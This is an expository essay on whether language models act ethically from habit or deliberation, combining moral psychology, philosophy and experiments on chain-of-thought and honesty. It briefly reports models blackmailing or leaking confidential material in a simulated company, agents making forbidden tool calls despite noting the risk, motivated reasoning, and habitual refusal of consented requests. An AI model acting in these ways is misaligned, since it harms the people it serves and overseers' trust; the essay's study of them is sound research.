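# Habit and Deliberation in the Ethical Behaviour of Language Models

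## What it means for a model to act from habit or from deliberation

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to produce text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks instead of merely continuing a passage. In familiar situations these assistants usually behave well, for example by refusing to help with a fraud or by keeping a confidence. It is much less clear why they do so. A model might act from habit, reacting in a fixed way to words and situations it met in training, or from deliberation, weighing the details of the case. Both produce the same behaviour in ordinary cases, but they can lead to different behaviour, and different mistakes, in a case unlike anything in training.

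### From text predictor to assistant

Training begins with pretraining. The developer feeds the network an enormous body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and has it predict each token from the ones before. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, set it out, pretraining maximises

L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the network takes into account, and Θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Nobody needs to label the text by hand. The result is a base model, which has picked up a great deal about how people discuss right and wrong but will continue a swindler's letter as readily as a sermon.

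Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In part of it, the developer trains the network on requests paired with good responses, and the network learns to produce similar ones. The rest uses rewards. In the best-known version, people compare answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training then makes answers that this network scores highly more likely. Another AI model can supply the preferences instead of people. For mathematics and code, a program can check the result and return +1 or −1. Anthropic began training for traits such as open-mindedness at this stage with its Claude 3 models, because it holds that a model's traits determine how it reacts to new and difficult situations.

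In their basic form, none of these methods determines how the network arrives at a good answer. Rewarding a refusal strengthens whatever in the network led to it, which could be an assessment of the request or a reaction to a single word in it.

Many models also write before they answer. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe a chain of thought as the text a reasoning model writes to itself while working out an answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the model can use written steps as scratch paper. A chain of thought is evidence of deliberation but not necessarily the deliberation itself. Thinking mode is a setting that makes a model write a chain of thought. A direct answer is a choice taken from the model before it has written any reasoning.

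Thinking mode produces very different amounts of reasoning in different models. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) turned it on in five models, using each provider's light setting, and the average chain of thought ranged from 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Thinking could not be turned fully off in Google's Gemini 3 Flash, because its lowest setting still allows a little reasoning.

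Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets later. It is hard to establish because, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, pretraining text now covers much of the internet and companies often do not specify their sources, so a dilemma that is new to the experimenter may already be in the model's training data.

### Telling habit from deliberation

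Animal psychologists have an established test for habit called outcome devaluation. They train an animal to act for a reward, make the reward worthless, and see whether the animal keeps acting. An animal that was acting for the reward stops, while one that was responding to a cue continues.

Continuing to respond after a reward has lost its value is weak evidence of habit by itself, because a confused animal also fails to adjust. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, therefore also tested whether a specific cue controlled the response. They gave twenty rats two levers and two cues made of light and sound. Under each cue only one lever delivered sugar pellets, and the pellets were the same for both levers. Half the rats then had injections that made them ill after eating the pellets, which put them off the pellets. In a test without pellets, these rats pressed about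 as much as the others, and both groups favoured the lever that matched the cue. In a second experiment, one cue led to pellets on only half of its appearances. Under that cue, rats that had gone off the pellets did press less, which showed that the habit depended on reliable cues.

The same idea applies to ethical conduct if the reasons for an action replace the reward. A model acts from habit when learned cues trigger its conduct. That conduct persists when the reasons for it no longer hold, and it may be absent when the cues are missing. A model deliberates when it weighs the features of the present case before acting, so that the result changes when the morally relevant features change.

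Suppose a model that handles a company's email is told to forward an employee's medical note to her manager. It refuses, which seems right. Now suppose the employee has asked for the note to be sent. A model acting from habit still refuses, because it is reacting to the word "medical". If she has not agreed, but the word is absent and the note mentions only that she will miss Thursdays for her infusions, the same model may forward it. A model that deliberates forwards the note if she has agreed and withholds it if she has not, whatever the wording.

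A contrast pair is two versions of a case that differ in one feature. A fair test needs pairs that differ in something relevant, such as consent, and pairs that differ in something irrelevant, such as the employee's surname. A model whose answer changed with both would be erratic rather than thoughtful. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) scores models on both kinds of change. The model must pick one of six actions, including vetoing, deferring and recalling an earlier commitment. The experimenters decide the expected action in advance and keep it out of the prompt. They check whether the choice shifts in the right direction when the decisive fact changes and stays the same when an irrelevant cue changes.

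An unchanged answer is not always evidence of habit. Earlier experiments with people seemed to show habits forming after a single day of training, because participants kept pressing a key for a food they had just eaten their fill of. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that many of these participants still wanted the food. They repeated the experiment with 107 students, using money so that the devalued outcome meant a loss. Most students adjusted, and those who did not were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. A model that refuses to forward the note despite the employee's consent may likewise have missed the consent in a long thread. Experimenters ought to check that the model noticed the consent before they call the refusal a habit.

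Persistence is also an unreliable sign of deliberation. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) considers counting how often a model repeats a measurement as a sign of its commitment to the task. But language models can get stuck repeating their own output, so the count cannot distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour.

A changed answer is also ambiguous, because post-training may have included many cases with consent and many without, in which case "she agreed" is just one more cue. A model with enough fine-grained habits would pass any test made of familiar pairs. Unfamiliar cases therefore matter a great deal. This also suggests treating deliberation as a matter of degree, measured by how many features a model's conduct responds to and in how many combinations that are new to it. Schulz and Scheuber think behaviour alone settles little, since a network can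 solve a simple task in many ways. They propose a devaluation experiment on identical copies of an AI agent, some trained briefly and some at length. The decisive step is to silence the pathway from cue to response inside the network.

### Why thinking mode is a separate matter

Whether a model writes out its reasoning is a separate question from whether its conduct responds to the case. All four combinations are possible, and the medical note can illustrate each. Direct answers therefore can't be equated with habit, or chains of thought with deliberation, as the contrast between fast intuition and slow reasoning in dual-process theories of psychology might suggest.

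| | Habit | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The model refuses on meeting the word "medical", even though the employee has asked for the note to go out. | The model replies with one word, which is "forward" when she has agreed and "withhold" when she has not. |
| Chain of thought | The model writes its usual paragraph about privacy, whatever the thread contains, and refuses. | The model finds her consent in the thread, considers how much the manager needs to know, and forwards that part. |

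Subramani tested how much reasoning OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do before it writes its first word, using puzzles that chain several facts together and instructing it to answer immediately. One puzzle requires the model to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport honours, count the letters of his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra got it right in all 20 attempts, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 30% of them. On a longer version, which describes Belgrade as the capital farthest down the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70%. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three.

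These puzzles test facts, and a model that can chain airports to elements may not be able to weigh duties the same way. But they show that, at least in recent large models, a lack of written reasoning is poor evidence that the model acted from reflex. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated that GPT-5.5, then a frontier model, succeeded half the time without a chain of thought on tasks that take a person about three minutes. Small models have more trouble reasoning without writing. In the experiments in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), most models failed even two-step questions, and only the largest, with 8 billion weights, reached about 50% accuracy. That paper also calls hidden reasoning and chain of thought "orthogonal", because a model that takes two hidden steps for each written one could in principle reason twice as deeply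 over the same length of text.

In the opposite corner of the table, developers can train a model on purpose to recite a formula. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a method called DirectRefusal, which inserts one fixed thinking passage into refusals of harmful requests. The model learns to refuse without reasoning about the request, even though its output contains a chain of thought.

Formulas can be harder to spot when the text varies. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for labelling sentences in written reasoning, applies the label "ethical deliberation" only to passages in which the model weighs principles and has not yet decided. The practical test is whether the passage could still end in a refusal. That is sensible for a reader who has only the text, but a passage can look undecided when the outcome is already fixed. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read a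 model's final answer from its internal activity long before the written reasoning revealed it, mainly on easy questions. Settling early does not show that the answer came from habit, because the model may have settled by weighing the features of the question or by reacting to one of them.

### Four ways for a case to be new

"New situation" covers several things, and a model can cope with one and fail at another.

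The mildest change to a dilemma is to reword it. Madur gave five models ten pairs of dilemmas, each pair telling the same story in different words, and every model reached the same verdict on both versions in at least nine pairs. A habit could produce the same consistency if it were triggered by the topic rather than by a particular phrase.

A model needs more than habit when familiar features appear in a new combination. The email model may have learned that medical notes are private and that emergencies justify disclosure, without ever seeing a private note in an emergency. Research on factual questions gives some reason to worry that it would fail to combine the two lessons. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models that have correctly stored two facts combine them reliably when the second step lies within what they were trained on, but fail when it lies outside.

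The setting can also change, most importantly from chat to acting with tools. In chat, the model says whether somebody should forward the note, while as an agent it has access to the mailbox and can forward the note itself. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a gap between knowing and doing, and compare it to a player who correctly predicts that the opponent will play rock and then plays scissors. *Mind the GAP* (2026) includes a measure of this pattern in agents, where the model identifies the risk in its written reasoning but makes the forbidden tool call anyway.

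Finally, a situation can have new stakes, where the action stays the same but matters more to other people or to the goal the model is pursuing. Forwarding the note might now save a contract on which the whole task depends. Experiments often change stakes and setting together. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lynch and colleagues placed models in a simulated company, with access to email and conflicting goals. Some of the models resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential material, although they did well on ordinary safety tests. Because the experiment introduced autonomy and conflict together, it does not show which of them mattered more.

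### Why the answer matters

If a model behaves well out of habit, its record of good conduct is evidence only about cases that resemble its training. A thousand correct refusals in chat are then weak evidence of how it will act as an agent with access to email. Deliberation could guide it in less familiar cases, because a model that weighs consent and harm can do so in a setting that nobody foresaw.

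Anthropic largely favours training its models to use judgment over giving them rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, the company's written account of how its model should behave, Askell and Carlsmith grant that rules are predictable and hard to manipulate, but argue that they often fail to anticipate every situation, whereas judgment can adapt. They also suspect that training a model on a narrow rule can affect its behaviour more broadly. For example, a model that learned always to recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person, might come to care more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) describes the approach as a bet that training models to reason about values, and not just to follow guardrails, will prove safer and more durable than racing to release products faster.

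Relying on deliberation has an obvious weakness, which is that bad arguments can persuade a model that weighs each case. *Chain of Risk* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts the user's harmful purpose while reasoning and keeps the same framing in its answer. A fixed refusal would have been better there. A related danger is motivated reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence to support what it is already doing. For example, it asks what the user probably intends and settles on whichever answer allows it to continue.

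Askell and Carlsmith also limit how much is left to Claude's judgment. They list a few things that it should never do, and they want it to refrain from undermining human oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning. These limits are meant to work rather like good habits, which Claude would keep to even when an argument against them looks convincing. How well this mixture of habit and judgment works depends on which parts of a model's conduct are really habit and which respond to reasons, and a specification cannot settle that.

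Researchers have studied the question through theory and experiments on people, by comparing the same model in and out of thinking mode, and by altering dilemmas one feature at a time. Others have tested whether the written reasoning determines the choice, taken measurements inside the network, or observed agents in unfamiliar settings. In training experiments, researchers vary what a model learns from and then observe how it behaves.

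## Habit and deliberation in human moral psychology and philosophy

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists tried to understand moral judgment by studying moral reasoning. Lawrence Kohlberg, the most influential of them, asked people whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife, and ranked their arguments by sophistication. He assumed that the arguments produced the verdicts. Later psychologists doubted this, and their theories give habit a much larger role in moral life. Researchers still disagree about whether these psychologists' experiments support their theories.

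### Verdicts that come before reasons

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) argued that people usually reach a moral verdict before they reason about it. Its best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college who decide to sleep together once. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people immediately say that this was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding until they remember the contraception, or they predict emotional damage, which the story rules out. Many end up saying that they can't explain it but know it is wrong. Haidt and his colleagues call this state moral dumbfounding.

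Haidt defines a moral intuition as a judgment of good or bad that appears in consciousness suddenly, without any awareness of weighing evidence or drawing an inference. Moral reasoning is conscious, effortful and step-by-step. In his social intuitionist model, the intuition causes the judgment. People reason afterwards, when somebody asks for a justification, and they defend the judgment as a lawyer defends a client.

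In Haidt's model, arguments mostly change other people's minds. One person's reasons can trigger a new intuition in a listener, and so can merely learning that friends condemn something. Private reasoning changes a person's judgment less often. She may reason her way to a conclusion that contradicts her intuition, but Haidt expects this mainly when the intuition is weak and she has attention to spare. She may also imagine herself in someone else's position and feel a competing intuition.

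Some of the evidence comes from a study in which Haidt and two colleagues told Americans and Brazilians stories about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants agreed that the acts hurt nobody but still usually called them wrong. Their discomfort at the thought of watching the acts predicted their verdicts better than their beliefs about harm did.

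In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Royzman, Kim and Leeman asked whether participants believed the story of two siblings whose incest was said to cause no harm. Across three studies, people tended to doubt that the siblings would come to no harm. Once the researchers excluded those doubters, along with people who thought that breaking a shared norm was itself a reason for disapproval, hardly anyone was dumbfounded. A participant who expects the siblings to regret the incest is responding to a feature of the case as she sees it, even though the experimenter has said that feature is absent.

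Fine's *Is the Emotional Dog Wagging Its Rational Tail, or Chasing It?* raises another difficulty. A quick judgment may come from earlier reasoning that a person has repeated until it became automatic. Somebody who thought hard about eating meat ten years ago may now feel an instant reluctance at the butcher's counter. An experiment that measures only the moment of judgment would count this as intuition without reasoning. It seems to me correct that the person didn't reason at that moment, but wrong to conclude that their judgment doesn't depend on reasoning.

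### Two processes and the trolley problem

Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist, gave deliberation a larger role. He started from two thought experiments in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger, although both actions kill one person and save five.

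Greene (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, proposed that the thought of pushing somebody to his death provokes an emotional response that the thought of hitting a switch does not. He and four colleagues ran two experiments, each with nine people, who judged the actions in 60 dilemmas "appropriate" or "inappropriate" while in a brain scanner. Some dilemmas were "personal" and involved harming someone up close, as in the footbridge case. Others were "impersonal", such as whether to keep the money from a lost wallet, or had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to take a bus or a train. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. People also took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject it, as if they first had to override an emotional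 response.

The dual-process theory of moral judgment grew from this. It attributes characteristically deontological judgments, which treat certain acts as wrong even when they would do more good than harm, to automatic emotional responses. It attributes characteristically utilitarian judgments, which favour the best overall outcome, to controlled reasoning. In Harvard Magazine's *Joshua Greene studies the scientific basis for moral decision-making*, Greene compares emotional responses to a camera's presets for portraits and landscapes, which are quick but inflexible, and reasoning to its manual mode.

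Brain scans cannot establish that reasoning causes a verdict, so Greene and his colleagues interfered with the reasoning in an experiment published in 2008. As Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* explains, participants judged dilemmas while watching a stream of digits and responding whenever a 5 appeared. If utilitarian judgments depend on controlled reasoning, this distraction should make them slower and less frequent. The distraction slowed utilitarian judgments but not deontological ones. But Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, points out that utilitarian judgments became no less frequent, contrary to the theory's prediction.

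Later experiments have not settled the question. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* compares 543 people who answered under time pressure with 559 who had to wait before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers to 48.6% of the dilemmas and the other group to 45.3%, but the difference was not significant. A smaller experiment with a distracting task also found no significant effect. By contrast, *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* lists experiments in which memorising patterns of dots or strings of digits made utilitarian choices less common.

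According to Kahane, the difference in response times did not hold up when researchers used better-controlled dilemmas. *Use of a Rasch model to predict response times* offers an explanation that doesn't require a slow utilitarian process. It proposes that people take longest when they are about equally drawn to both options, whichever they then choose.

In *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), Bago and De Neys tested more directly whether people reach utilitarian answers only after deliberating. Participants answered each dilemma twice, first against a short deadline while holding a pattern in memory, and then with time to think. In most cases where the final answer was utilitarian, the hurried one had been utilitarian too. If utilitarian answers came from deliberation, people should have first refused to sacrifice anyone and then corrected themselves. *Dual processes and moral conflict*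 presents evidence that people who refuse the sacrifice are also intuitively sensitive to the greater number of lives it would save.

Greene has accepted much of this. In his commentary *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he grants that sacrificial dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one, but he maintains that there are two distinct processes, mainly because of studies of people with brain damage. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area that helps to bring emotion into decisions, approve of sacrificing one person to save several more often than other people do. Kahane interprets this finding differently, because the patients give these answers quickly, which is odd if the answers require effortful reasoning.

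Kahane's main objection is that the experiments fail to separate what a judgment recommends from how people reach it. Kant held that one must not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. Most people find it obvious that one should lie, so the utilitarian answer is intuitive and the deontological answer takes effort. Pushing the stranger is both utilitarian and counterintuitive, so the footbridge case cannot show which of these features demands the extra thought. In a brain-imaging study that separated the two features, Kahane and colleagues found similar activity for counterintuitive judgments, whether utilitarian or deontological.

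He also notices that people who approve of the push usually call it permissible but not obligatory, whereas a strict utilitarian would have to call it obligatory. These people have probably weighed a duty to save lives against a duty not to kill, which is deliberation but not a calculation of the best total outcome. Reflection can also favour rules. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. Some language models also depart from the pattern dual-process theory predicts for people.

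Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, criticize researchers for inferring how people reasoned from the answers they gave. If half the participants would divert the trolley, researchers conclude that half reasoned as utilitarians. The same split could come from people answering at random, or from a single process that makes many errors. Quinlan and Cohen also call dual-process theory unfalsifiable, which goes rather far, since Bago and De Neys found evidence against it. But they are right that a verdict does not show how someone reached it, so counting utilitarian answers is a poor way to measure deliberation in anyone.

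### Cached and planned values

Cushman (2013) proposed a more useful distinction, drawn from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from reward and punishment. One process attaches value directly to actions, while the other works out an action's value from its expected outcomes. He argued that contrasting emotion with reason was a mistake because each process needs both. Somebody who would sacrifice one person to save five must care about the five, while somebody who recoils from pushing someone must first have recognised the act as a push.

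An agent of the first kind stores, or caches, a single number Q for each action in each kind of situation. After every attempt it adjusts the number:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward or punishment that followed, and α is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the agent corrects each time. The number summarises how things went in the past but not why. Learning theorists call this kind of learning model-free, because the agent has no model of what its actions cause.

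A model-based agent has such a model and uses it to plan:

Q = Σ P(outcome | act) × V(outcome)

It multiplies the value V of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if it acts, and adds up the results.

Suppose a child pushes other children and each push ends in tears and a scolding, which counts as r = −1. With α = 0.2 and a starting value of 0, the cached value falls to −0.2 after one push, −0.36 after two and about −0.99 after twenty. Then the child joins a game in which everyone wears thick padding and enjoys being pushed. A planner who understands the padding computes a value of 0 at once. The cached value is still about −0.79 after one harmless push, −0.63 after two and −0.51 after three, and it takes fourteen harmless pushes to come within 0.05 of zero. A child who avoids pushing never experiences those harmless pushes, so the aversion can last indefinitely.

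The outcome-devaluation test for animals relies on this difference, but uses a reward instead of a punishment. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants is acting on a cached value. Rats keep pressing under some conditions and stop under others, which Cushman takes as a sign that they have both kinds of process.

People show signs of cached values as well. Cushman and colleagues asked volunteers to perform pretend harms, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter or hitting a plastic pipe inside a trouser leg with a hammer. The volunteers expected no injury, but their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, and constricted more than when they watched somebody else perform the same act. If they had been reacting to an imagined injury, watching should have had much the same effect. In another set of studies, people who disliked the idea of stabbing a fellow actor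 with a stage knife were more likely to condemn sacrificing one person for five, even when two years separated the questions.

On this account, pushing somebody feels wrong because people have learned from experience that pushing causes harm, and most people have no such experience with railway switches. Cushman therefore predicts that people will judge it worse to push a man off the bridge with their hands than with their buttocks, given equal contact and force. Harm by unusual means should arouse less aversion, which is a serious weakness in any agent that relies on its aversions to avoid doing harm.

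Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds a third influence, a fixed reflex to hold back when a bad outcome is expected. For each action, her model adds up the cached value, the planned value and the reflex's contribution, and the action with the higher total becomes more likely, so habit and deliberation both shape a single choice. This could explain why people object less to dropping the stranger through a trapdoor than to pushing him, though he dies in both cases. She also describes how deliberation can retrain habit. Imagining an action's outcome during planning updates the cached value as a real outcome would, so the child in the padded game could learn partly by thinking about it.

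*The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision-Making* (Greene and Young, 2020) describes research that fits the idea of learned aversions. Imprisoned psychopaths showed weaker responses to signs of distress in brain areas that include the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. If a victim's distress normally acts as the punishment, a person who barely registers it would learn little from it.

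Ayars (2016) doubts that cached values can explain moral judgment. People learn to avoid many things, such as touching hot stoves, without thinking them immoral, so moral judgment must involve more than learned avoidance. There is also little evidence for the prediction that people with different histories of punishment will make different moral judgments. Cushman himself concedes that the aversion to incest is probably at least partly innate, and that people often apply explicit rules consciously and with effort.

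He answers the problem of rules by suggesting that learned values may attach to mental steps as well as to bodily movements. This blurs the distinction, because careful reasoning can then begin with a habitual step. A person might bring the rule "lying is wrong" to mind out of habit, because doing so has gone well in the past, and then apply it carefully.

### When planning is the worse guide

Planning is not a better guide than habit in general, because the values it produces are only as accurate as the probabilities and values it starts from. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, criticises the assumption that deliberate thinking is correct by definition.

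Suppose an act gains the agent 0.3, but its value falls by 1 if there is a real victim. If the probability of a real victim is 0.9, a well-informed agent computes a planned value of 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6 and refrains. An agent that wrongly puts the probability at 0.1 computes 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2 and goes ahead, even though it cares about the victim just as much and calculates correctly. The choice changes at a probability of 0.3. An agent with a cached value of −0.99 for this kind of act would refrain whatever it believed about the victim.

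The error can come from self-interest. Someone who wants the 0.3 has a motive to conclude that the victim isn't real, or won't mind, and people, whom Haidt compares to lawyers, are good at reaching such conclusions. This motivated reasoning can distort the estimate without changing the person's values. It is also hard to notice in oneself, since each step of the calculation looks responsible.

Planning also takes a lot of computation, and the number of possible sequences of actions and outcomes grows so quickly that no agent can examine them all. Crockett suggests that people stop exploring a line of thought when they reach something unpleasant, and so miss any good that would follow. She thinks rules may help keep people out of trouble when outcomes are uncertain. A cached aversion to an action is a crude safeguard, but a clever argument that the action is unlikely to hurt anyone does not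 weaken it.

### Cooperation and honesty under time pressure

Economic games with real money record what people actually do, rather than what they say they would do in a trolley dilemma. Putting players under time pressure is a simple, if rough, way to limit deliberation.

Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012) that people are more generous when they decide quickly. In their game, four strangers each chose how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and shared out equally. Players who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than players who had to wait. The researchers proposed that people develop a habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them in daily life, where they meet again and have reputations, and that they carry this habit into an anonymous game where cooperating does not benefit them.

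In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of the experiments following an agreed plan. Among players who kept to the time limits, the hurried ones gave 10.4 percentage points more, similar to the original result. But about two-thirds of the players under time pressure had missed the deadline. When everyone was included, the hurried group gave 0.4 points less. Leaving out the slow players probably produced the effect, because people who take longer may also give less. Including everyone preserves the random assignment, and that analysis does not support the idea that haste makes people generous.

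Studies of honesty also conflict. In *Time Pressure and Honesty in a Deception Game* (2019), Capraro, Schulz and Rand gave 1,389 people the chance to earn more by misleading another participant, and those under time pressure lied less. In *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (2019), Köbis and colleagues combined 73 results from 12,711 people. They found that pushing people to rely on intuition raised the odds of lying by nearly half when the lie harmed nobody in particular, but had no significant effect when it harmed an identifiable person. The studies they combined varied a great deal, and relatively few involved an identifiable victim.

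The most likely interpretation is that haste doesn't make people more or less moral in general, but favours whatever they already find easiest, which might be keeping money for themselves or not cheating someone. A short deadline is also an imprecise way to test this, since it can make people misread the rules as easily as it can stop them from deliberating.

### Habits that respond to reasons

The psychologists mostly picture habit as fixed and blind. A much older tradition in philosophy holds that a good habit can contain judgment.

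Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become just by doing just acts, as builders learn to build by building. But a person acts justly only if she knows what she is doing, chooses it for its own sake and acts from a settled character. She also needs practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. Aristotle compares good natural dispositions without it to a powerful body that cannot see and falls harder because it is strong. For cases that a general law failed to foresee, he recommends a standard that adapts to the case, like the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the stone.

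In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguishes drill from training. Drill produces habits, in which each performance copies the last, while training produces intelligent capacities, in which the learner adjusts each performance in light of earlier ones. A recruit learns to slope arms by drill and to read maps by training. Ryle's mountaineer, crossing icy rocks in the dark, is thinking about what he is doing because he tests his footing and is ready for a slip, even though he does not recite rules to himself before each step. On this view, intelligence lies in how conduct varies with circumstances and does not require prior inner speech.

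In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), Julia Annas compares virtue to a practical skill such as playing the piano, and contrasts it with a routine such as driving the same way to work. A driver following a routine can end up at the office by mistake on a Saturday. An expert pianist also plays without deliberating over every note, yet can respond to a new piece or a different hall. To reach that point, a learner has to understand why the teacher does things, not merely imitate what the teacher does.

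In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), Peter Railton answers Haidt by arguing that the emotional system learns what to expect about risks, benefits and other people, so an intuition can draw on far more experience than a person can put into words. In reply to people who find the condemnation of Julie and Mark irrational, he describes siblings who play Russian roulette for fun and come away unhurt. Most of us would still say they were wrong to play, despite the lucky outcome, so an intuition about risk can be sound even when the person who has it explains it poorly.

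These accounts describe intuition at its best, but people also have confident intuitions that are merely prejudice. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), concluded that experts' intuitions deserve trust when their surroundings are regular enough to learn from and they get good feedback. A chess player has both. Someone who breaks bad news to a patient, or decides whether to report a colleague, may never find out whether they did the right thing. So Railton has shown that educated moral intuition is possible, but not how much of it anyone has.

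### What the theories predict for unfamiliar cases

If post-training gives a language model something like cached values, we would expect it to make two opposite mistakes: refusing harmless requests that resemble those it was penalised for answering, and going along with harms that resemble none of them. Telling the model that an act is now harmless should make little difference, and further training on harmless examples should weaken the refusal only gradually. Going along with unfamiliar harms is the more dangerous mistake because the model would have no learned aversion to them, much as people have little learned aversion to flipping a railway switch.

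A model that plans should change its choice as soon as it learns the relevant fact, and its mistakes should depend on its beliefs. If it believes that the people in a scenario are probably invented, it may do something to them that it would refuse to do to people it believed were real. Experimenters could test this by varying how believable the victims are while keeping the act the same. If habit and planning combine as in Crockett's account, varying believability should shift the choice only partway, and by less where the learned aversion is strong.

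Applied to a language model, Haidt's theory predicts that refuting the model's stated reasons for a moral verdict will usually lead it to give new reasons rather than change the verdict. Pressure from people or other models should be more likely to change the verdict than the model's own private reflection. Kahane's account implies that extra reasoning has no fixed moral direction. It can lead a model away from whichever answer comes most easily to it, and may make the model either stricter about duty or more willing to make trade-offs.

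On the accounts of Ryle, Annas and Railton, how the model learned matters most. Drilling it on near-identical examples should lead it to repeat the trained response, however much it writes before it answers. Training it on varied cases, with feedback that depends on the reasons for acting, might lead it to give direct answers that change when consent or harm changes, even in combinations it has never seen.

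## Comparing a model's answers with and without reasoning

The simplest way to find out how reasoning affects a model's ethical choices is to give it the same case twice. The experimenter records the model's direct answer, then lets it write a chain of thought and records its new answer. Because the weights are the same both times, a change in the answer cannot come from differences in training, as it can when researchers compare two different models.

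An experimenter can get the direct answer by labelling two options A and B and reading the probability that the model gives each letter as its next token. If A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3, the model has answered A without writing anything. The experimenter then lets the model reason, asks for a decision and reads the probabilities of the two letters again.

Comparing a model's answers with and without reasoning measures the effect of written reasoning, not of all deliberation, since a model may weigh the case before it writes anything. The written reasoning may also lead the model away from a sound first answer, so a changed answer is not always a better one.

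### Honesty that costs money

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, compared models' answers with and without reasoning at Google DeepMind, using dilemmas in which honesty costs money. They wrote some of the dilemmas themselves, in a set called DoubleBind. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and you can accept the praise or correct the manager and lose a raise. The amount of the raise varies from $1,000 to $100,000. They also took cases about honesty from an existing collection, DailyDilemmas, and added similar costs. In one of these, a player in an online match finds a bug that guarantees victory and can report it or use it to win the prize money.

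The researchers tested six Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models with 4 to 30 billion weights. They told each model to reason for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or without a set length.

The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered directly. Reasoning made them more honest in every family, and longer reasoning generally made them more honest still. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which has a built-in thinking mode, also became more honest, but setting its thinking to low, medium or high made little difference. In Capraro, Schulz and Rand's experiment, by contrast, people lied less when they had to hurry.

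The direct answers depended on the details of the case. In the Gemma models, the probability of the honest answer fell as its cost rose, so these models had taken the sum into account before writing anything. A reflex triggered by the topic of honesty would not have varied with the amount, though a larger raise may be a poor reason to lie. The models also tended to choose whichever option came last, although the order was plainly irrelevant. Reasoning weakened this tendency. It increased honesty in both orders, but more so when the deceptive option came last.

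The models only said which of two options was better, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not capture what a model would do under stress. A model that advises a player to report the bug might still exploit one during its own task. The two options also leave out much of what a tactful person might do, such as first asking the teammate how to handle it. The researchers decided which option was deceptive, and in DoubleBind they counted keeping quiet about undeserved praise as deception.

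### Whether deceptive answers are less stable

Yuan and colleagues attribute the increase in honesty to the arrangement of the model's internal states. They propose that honest answers occupy a large region of these states and deceptive answers occupy smaller ones that the model easily leaves. Each sentence of a chain of thought shifts the model's internal state a little, so after enough sentences the model will usually be in the large region, regardless of what it wrote.

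They tested this by disturbing the models in three ways. They paraphrased the dilemmas, changing the wording, the punctuation and the order of the options. They had a model reason about the same case five times, with some randomness in its choice of words. And they added random noise to the network's activity at one layer while it was writing. In all three tests, deceptive answers flipped to honest ones much more often than the reverse.

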